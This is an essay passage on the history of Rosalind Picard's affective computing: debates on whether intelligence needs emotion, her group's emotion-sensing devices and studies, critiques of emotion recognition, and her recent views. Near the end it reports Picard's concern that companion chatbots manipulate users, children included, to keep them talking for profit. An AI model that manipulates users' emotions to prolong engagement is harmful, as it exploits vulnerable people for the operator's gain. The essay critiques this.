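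Sloman granted that Damasio offered a theory as well as a correlation, and that the conclusion could be true even though this argument for it fails. But he thought somatic markers could not account for many human emotions. A person can admire someone's courage while being jealous of their wealth, and it is hard to see how a bodily signal could express both thoughts. Grief or infatuation can also last for years while bodily states come and go. These examples count against somatic markers as a general theory of emotion, but less against the idea that markers help people choose, since a crude signal of "bad" may be enough for that.

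Sloman also denied that all choices depend on emotion. He argued that people can learn to decide between conflicting motives calmly, or even coldly, on the basis of preferences or principles. He cited his own experience, which is not very strong evidence because a marker might influence someone who feels calm. Picard made a similar point in 2003 when she compared emotion to the weather, which people fail to notice until there is a blizzard. But if emotion can be present when nobody notices it, researchers need an independent way to detect it, and the disputes over the Iowa task show how difficult that is.

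Sloman's most important objection is that "intelligence requires emotion" is either trivially true or false, depending on what "emotion" means. If the word covers every goal and preference, he argued in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), the claim is trivially true, because nobody can select an option without preferring it to others. If it refers only to states in which one part of the mind disrupts another, the claim is false, because such states often interfere with sensible decisions. He complained that people put a general preference for saving effort in the same category as fear of a stampeding herd. In *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion* (2001), he added that people disagree about whether surprise or pain is an emotion, so it is rash to assume that building machines with emotions is a well-defined aim.

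Picard could take a position between the two halves of the dilemma by defining an emotion-like mechanism as a fast, learned signal of good or bad that redirects attention and narrows deliberation. Many preferences don't work this way, so her claim would no longer be trivial, and such a signal need not be disruptive most of the time. But the claim would then be an engineering hypothesis, which evidence from Damasio's patients alone cannot establish.

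Sloman accepted part of that hypothesis. In 1981 he and Monica Croucher argued that intelligent robots would be capable of emotional states. They drew on Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, who in 1967 described emotion as a kind of interruption. Simon reasoned that a mind with many needs can pursue only a few goals at once, so it must be able to drop what it is doing when something urgent comes up. A robot with limited time and computing power in a fast-changing world has the same problem. Sloman and Croucher concluded that it would need quick mechanisms, which Sloman later called alarms, to interrupt its slower thinking. Because alarms have to be fast, they are fairly crude and will sometimes interrupt when they shouldn't.

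The claim in the 1981 paper was that intelligence requires alarms and that emotional states can arise as a by-product, but Sloman said that many readers took it to mean that intelligence requires emotions. Similarly, a smoke detector sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes go off because of burnt toast, but nobody needs the false alarms. An alarm that never interrupted anything would be useless, though, so a robot that needs alarms also needs some interruptions. If Picard counts a justified interruption as emotion-like and Sloman doesn't, they may disagree about the word "emotion" more than about how to build the robot.

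### Picard's concession in 2003

By 2003 Picard had moved much closer to Sloman on what machines need. Eva Hudlicka, playing devil's advocate, had argued to her that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, so computers need not copy an emotional system that may be an evolutionary dead end. Picard replied that work by Damasio, LeDoux and others had "solidly refuted" the idea that emotions are mostly a nuisance. But she accepted Hudlicka's main point, writing that the fact that every intelligent creature we know of has emotions "does not mean that intelligence requires emotion". She suggested that a machine might have a better way to do some of the same jobs, just as the wheel provides locomotion without resembling a leg, and that there might even be intelligent aliens with nothing like emotion.

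This does not answer the car-horn objection, because Picard still took Damasio's work to show that emotion is vital to human decisions. But she no longer inferred that every possible intelligent machine needs it too. In 1997 she had written that computers "will have to have" emotions or emotion-like mechanisms, which is hard to reconcile with the wheel example unless a wheel counts as a leg-like mechanism. She could count it as one because it does part of a leg's job, but then any successful alternative to emotion would also count as emotion-like, and no machine could prove her wrong.

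### The 1997 prediction and today's agents

In her 1997 book, Picard predicted that if computers lack emotions and emotion-like mechanisms, "we can expect them to have problems like those of Elliot". Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs on their own, now provide a test of this prediction. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed, without human help, research tasks that its staff had given them. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

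An agent doing several hours' worth of work must repeatedly choose what to try next from far more possibilities than it can check. If it behaved like Elliot choosing an appointment, it would rarely finish. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that the agents did best at monitoring training runs, with an estimated success rate of 79%, compared with 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring is largely a matter of noticing what deserves attention, and Picard might have expected the agents to need emotion for it.

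Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the rising rates are an imperfect measure of the agents' ability. The rates also don't record how the agents failed. Some may have fussed over unimportant details, as Elliot did, while others may have written bad code.

A more serious difficulty is that Elliot could do well on tasks that other people set for him but failed in ordinary life, where nobody tells a person which problem matters and each choice changes the next. OpenAI's researchers chose the agents' tasks, so the agents could succeed without good priorities of their own. There is some sign of this weakness in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which reports that researchers still criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But the researchers also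 said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Blaming the weakness on a lack of emotion would repeat the mistake in the car-horn argument, since an agent might lack judgement for many other reasons.

As far as anyone has described, engineers did not design an emotion system into these agents. Their success is therefore good evidence against the strong version of Picard's claim, that engineers must build emotions into a machine for it to make good decisions in complicated situations. It is weaker evidence against the version that allows for emotion-like mechanisms, because training could have produced some unintentionally. The emotion vectors in Claude are an obvious candidate for such a mechanism.

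Researchers could test whether a model needs emotion vectors by suppressing them and seeing whether its decisions deteriorate as Elliot's did. They would have to check that its memory and reasoning still worked, because the suppression might have damaged the model more generally. Sofroniew and colleagues' steering experiments are more precise than a brain tumour, but they were designed to show whether emotion vectors influence a model's choices, not whether the model needs them to choose well.

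## What the MIT group built and the turn to emotion recognition

Picard's research group spent little time on whether machines need emotion to decide well. *Toward Computers That Recognize and Respond to User Emotion* (Picard, 2000) described the group's work since 1997 and left out emotion-like mechanisms. Picard wrote that she was involved in some research on those mechanisms outside the Media Lab. Her students at the Lab were building devices that detect a user's emotion and programs that respond to it.

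The group turned to emotion recognition partly because people were furious with their computers. Picard told Singularity University about a man in Texas who shot his and a chef in New York who threw one into a deep fryer. The Media Lab was working on machines that perceive, and she thought they should perceive a user's annoyance. An early recording supported her view. A student played the violent video game *Doom* while wearing sensors, and Picard told Durham that the biggest change in his signals came when the software malfunctioned, not when an enemy machine-gunned his character.

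### Devices for showing emotion

Some of the group's devices relied on users to report how they felt. Matt Norwood fitted the lab's coffee machine with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down for customers to tap. The machine logged each tap along with which of its 31 operating states it was in, so a designer could see which error messages annoyed people most. But people have to stop what they are doing to report a feeling. In classroom experiments decades earlier, students who had a button for signalling confusion forgot to press it because they were busy trying to understand the lecture.

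Other devices worked while the user did something else. A pair of glasses sensed muscle movement in the brow, which people tend to furrow in confusion and raise in interest. The TouchPhone showed each speaker a colour that went from blue to red as the other speaker gripped the handset harder. It did not interpret the grip. When one reserved engineering student's colour turned a steady red, Picard thought he might just have shifted his hand, but he told her that her question had stressed him.

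The group also asked nine regular users of a large software package how they would like to express displeasure. Five wanted a button, and four wanted something to hit or squeeze. Nobody chose a camera, although cameras later became a main tool of commercial emotion recognition.

### Inferring a hidden state

A tight grip or a furrowed brow is only a clue. The hidden Markov model in Picard's 1995 report gets from such clues to unseen states of interest, joy and distress. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a machine listens to someone's voice and has these probabilities:

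| State | Probability of a trembling voice | Probability of a loud voice |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Joy | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Distress | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that all three states are equally likely at the start, and that at the next observation a distressed person is still distressed with probability 0.7, interested with probability 0.2 and joyful with probability 0.1. The machine detects a trembling voice and then a loud one.

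By itself, the loud voice suggests joy. But the machine scores whole sequences:

- Distress, then distress: 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14
- Distress, then joy: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.03
- Distress, then interest: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

A sequence that starts with interest or joy can't score above 0.1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.06, because a trembling voice is rare in those states. So the machine infers that the person is probably still distressed. Ten observations would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences, but the machine doesn't have to score them all. After each observation, it keeps only the best sequence ending in each state and extends those three.

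Raul Fernandez, a student in the group, used hidden Markov models slightly differently. Twenty-four people solved visual puzzles for a chance at a $100 prize, and from time to time the mouse seemed to stick. For each person, Fernandez trained one model on skin-conductance and blood-volume signals from when the mouse stuck, and another on signals from when it worked normally. The program then chose whichever model better fitted a new stretch of signals. It did significantly better than chance for 21 of the 24 people, though it made many mistakes. Fernandez could check whether the mouse had stuck, but he had to assume that this had frustrated the person.

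### Eight emotions from one person

In a 2001 study, Picard, Elias Vyzas and Jennifer Healey tried to recognise emotions by name. They recorded a single student over several weeks, whereas researchers in most such experiments recorded many people once and looked for averages. Each day the student used mental imagery to bring on eight states: no emotion, anger, hatred, grief, platonic love, romantic love, joy and reverence. Four sensors on the skin measured muscle tension, skin conductance, blood volume pulse and breathing. Their program identified the right state 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

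The program distinguished not only levels of arousal but also pleasant from unpleasant emotions with similar arousal, although many psychologists had believed that such signals reveal only how aroused a person is. The signals for one emotion could vary more from day to day than the signals for different emotions varied within a day, so the researchers had to develop methods to correct for the daily variation.

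Picard warned in 2003 that the study did not show that computers can recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy. The program had to choose among only eight options and had been trained on only one person's data. She compared it to early speech recognisers, which could tell which of eight digits a familiar speaker had said. The student also produced the emotions on request, so the program may have learned how her body responded when she imagined grief, which may differ from how it responds when she is grieving.

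### A computer that apologises

Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Picard tested how a computer should respond to a frustrated user. They asked 70 people to try an easy, boring web game, with a prize as an incentive. The game kept freezing for 36 of them and ran smoothly for the other 34. Each person then answered questions from one of three text programs, all friendly and about equally long. The first asked only about the game. The second also asked how the person felt, but offered no sympathy. The third, the emotion-support agent, never called itself "I". It put the person's feelings into words, let them correct its description, expressed sympathy and sometimes apologised on the computer's behalf.

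Everyone then had to play the game for another three minutes, and could continue for up to twenty. People who had used the support agent played significantly longer than the others. The chance to vent made no significant difference.

The researchers took longer play as a sign of less frustration, reasoning that people avoid someone who has just annoyed them. But the agent also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen, so they may have stayed partly out of politeness or because they liked the program. The agent asked people how they felt and replied considerately, which required neither a camera nor any emotion of its own. This supports the part of the interaction claim about responding to emotion.

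Tim Bickmore found a similar effect over a longer period. He built a conversational character to support people through a month-long exercise programme. On both day 7 and day 27, users trusted and liked it more than a version without social skills, even though they doubted that it really cared. In an interview with the philosopher Christopher Watkin, Picard recalled that a therapist who advised the project had described empathy as almost a formula, in which you rephrase what the person said and add a word for the emotion. The therapist said this worked even when her own therapist did it to her.

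### Autism, seizures and two companies

Picard saw a parallel between computers and autistic people who have difficulty recognising emotions. Her student Kathi Blocher built a system that showed short videos to autistic children aged three to seven and asked them to pick up the stuffed dwarf with the matching emotion. Several children improved within the program, but the group had only early signs that this carried over to everyday life.

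Later work gave autistic people information about themselves. In her memoir, Picard described a young woman called Jodie, who wore a wristband that measured skin conductance, movement and temperature. While Jodie waited to give a delayed talk, a friend told her that pacing wasn't helping and that she should stop. The recording showed that her skin conductance had fallen while she paced and risen after she stopped and began making repetitive movements. When her friend saw the graph, he said he would not tell her to stop again. But skin conductance cannot identify an emotion. Jodie's highest peaks came during her talk and could have meant fear or excitement.

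Picard and Rana el Kaliouby, a researcher in her group, founded Affectiva in 2009 to sell this kind of technology. The company came to focus on software that reads faces, which advertisers used to test commercials. It dropped the wristband, and Picard left. Smart Eye, a Swedish eye-tracking company, bought Affectiva in 2021 and now uses the technology in cars and media research.

Picard kept working on wearable sensors. A student had borrowed two wristbands for his autistic younger brother, and Picard noticed an enormous rise in skin conductance on only one wrist. She learned that the boy had had a seizure soon after the rise. In 2014 her new company, Physiio, merged with Empatica, an Italian sensor maker, and in 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared Empatica's Embrace watch for detecting certain seizures. When the watch detects a likely seizure, it alerts the wearer, and unless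 the wearer cancels the alarm, it calls for help and sends their location. According to CEOInterviews.AI's profile *Rosalind Picard*, she received an IEEE medal in April 2026 for her work on wearables and credited Empatica with the first smartwatch of this kind to win clearance.

Seizure detection is much easier to verify than emotion recognition, because doctors can check the watch against video and brain recordings, whereas researchers have no comparable way to check whether someone felt reverence. The watch detects a medical event, so its success provides little evidence about whether machines can recognise emotions.

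### Did the group retreat?

Affective computing was already concerned with reading emotion in its early years, so it is misleading to describe its history as a retreat from machines that have emotions to machines that read them. The 1995 table sorted computers only by whether they perceive and express affect. In 1998 Picard told First Monday that "in practice" her group was trying to build computers that recognise emotion, help people communicate it and respond to it. In 2003 she wrote that the question of how computers could better serve people's needs motivated much of affective computing.

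Still, the group neglected part of the original plan. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Picard said her concept of affective computing had also included machines with mechanisms that work like human emotion, but that recognition and response were probably what her group had "worked on the hardest". She had told Durham that giving machines emotions was "a lot harder to swallow" than having them recognise ours, because emotions can do harm as well as good. She had also expressed doubt in *Affective Computing* that machines could feel.

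The wider field may also have turned to emotion recognition for the practical reason that suitable data was available. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* argues that the psychology of expression suited machine learning because both relied on facial images and emotion labels. Researchers could train a program on thousands of labelled faces, but nobody had a similar collection showing which emotions would improve a machine's decisions.

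Some researchers at MIT did build emotion-like mechanisms. In 2000, Picard cited outside research by Juan Velásquez on controlling robots with emotions. In the late 1990s, Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robotic head with large eyes and movable ears, at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Kismet had drives for company, stimulation and rest. If someone waved a toy too close to its face, its internal measure of fear could rise until it pulled back and looked frightened, and people usually responded by giving it more room. The fear was useful, but Kismet's choices were too simple to show whether emotion is necessary for good decisions.

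Picard also worked on decision-making with her student Hyungil Ahn. In 2005 they proposed a framework in which an agent learns from external rewards, such as points in a game, and from internal rewards produced by its own cognition and emotion. They said their aim was to help machines make smarter and more human-like decisions. In 2010 Picard still listed "models of affect that improve decision making and learning" among her research interests, which suggests that she had not abandoned her claim about emotion and decisions.

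Researchers elsewhere pursued the same idea in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. In 2015 Joost Broekens and colleagues linked joy and distress to an agent's prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V(s) is the total reward it expected from its old situation, V(s′) is what it expects from the new one, and γ discounts future rewards. Suppose it expected 5 points, receives 2, and now expects another 4. If γ is 0.9, then δ = 2 + 3.6 − 5 = 0.6, a little joy. If it instead expects only 1 more point, δ = 2 + 0.9 − 5 = −2.1, which is distress. But many reinforcement learning agents calculate δ anyway, and calling it joy doesn't improve their decisions.

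A 2014 experiment by Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva is more relevant to Picard's claim. They gave agents extra rewards modelled on the judgements that psychologists think produce emotions, such as whether a situation is new or under control. In simulated searches for food, agents that could perceive only part of their surroundings did better with these rewards than with only a reward for reaching the goal. So emotion-like mechanisms can help a limited agent, though other extra rewards might have helped just as much.

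### Can machines read emotions at all?

*Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review of the evidence, concluded that facial movements are not a reliable guide to what a person feels, which is a scientific problem for emotion recognition. People scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke.

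A calculation shows why the second finding matters. Suppose people in an office are angry 10% of the time, scowl 30% of the time when angry, and scowl 5% of the time when they aren't. They then spend 0.10 × 0.30 = 3% of their time scowling in anger and 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% scowling for other reasons. If a camera detected scowls perfectly and reported every one as anger, 60% of its reports would be wrong.

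Picard had answered earlier versions of this objection in 2003. Critics argued that a computer can't observe much of what happens in an emotion, such as changes in blood chemistry, and that people vary too much in how they express emotions. She replied that people often can't label their own feelings either, and that a partial solution can still be useful. A computer can also ask "how's it going?" when its reading is uncertain. She compared emotions to weather, which has names for extremes such as blizzards but not for most of the states in between, and she did not expect machines to label states that have no names. By then her group had moved from naming emotions to detecting whether someone's use of a computer was going well or the computer was annoying them.

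This is a good answer for a company that wants to find the worst part of its software, but not for one that claims its product can tell whether an employee is angry. Picard seems to agree, since she told Watkin that emotion recognition "is not recognizing your feelings". In her account, the program applies the label a person would probably give the same signals, and it needs information about the context. She also said that claims that consumer devices can measure stress are usually inaccurate.

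More powerful AI has not removed the difficulty of inferring emotions from faces. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (2026) describes how a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office in 2020 with doors that opened when someone smiled. Such a system can detect smiles perfectly without showing whether the staff are happy. Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern, explains in the article why machine learning has not settled the debate over how to classify emotions.

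Language models do much better when given a written description of the situation. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a given situation probably feels or what they should do about it. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for people in earlier studies. The questions include the context that a camera lacks, so the result is compatible with Barrett's objection.

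The European Union's AI Act reflects similar doubts. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites these systems' limited reliability and lack of specificity. A school in the EU could not use Picard's computer piano teacher if it looked for distress in a pupil's face, though the ban does not cover a tutor that infers distress only from what the pupil writes.

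Picard also wants restrictions, and CEOInterviews.AI quotes her as saying that limits on lie detectors, which US employers generally may not use on staff, should extend to emotion recognition. This fits her group's long-standing rule that people should choose whether to share their emotions.

### Picard on chatbots

Picard's recent criticism is mainly about programs that respond to emotion. In 2000 she thought a "virtual friend" was not ready for commercial use and could manipulate people. Companies now sell such friends to millions. When Pillay (2026) asked her about emotionally skilled AI in *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*, she said she was "really troubled" that companies were not using the technology to help people flourish. She told Watkin that companies earn more the longer they keep people talking, and she worried especially about children who would learn about relationships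 from a program that requires nothing in return.

In its experiment, Picard's group measured success by how long people kept playing after a sympathetic program had talked to them. The researchers wanted to relieve frustration, but a company that wants to keep people online could use the same technique and measure. Picard does not reject the technique. She told Watkin about a man who learned kinder ways of talking from a program, practised them on his wife, and then stopped using it.

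Picard now says more firmly than she did in the 1990s that existing machines feel nothing. "There's no consciousness there", she told Watkin, although she allowed that people might someday make consciousness, perhaps with a different kind of hardware. Her explanation that chatbots just follow programmed instructions is less convincing, since nobody programmed Claude's emotion vectors. She told Pillay that engineers can build emotionally intelligent systems without settling whether AI has emotions.

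Recently, Picard has said less about whether machines need emotions to make good decisions. The closest remark is in ACM ByteCast's undated summary of an interview, where she is reported as saying that impressive AI systems have "a shaky foundation without emotions or morals" and are not trustworthy enough for medical decisions. The remedy given in the summary is to use science and data alongside AI, not to give AI emotions, although the remark resembles her claim that machines need emotions to decide well.
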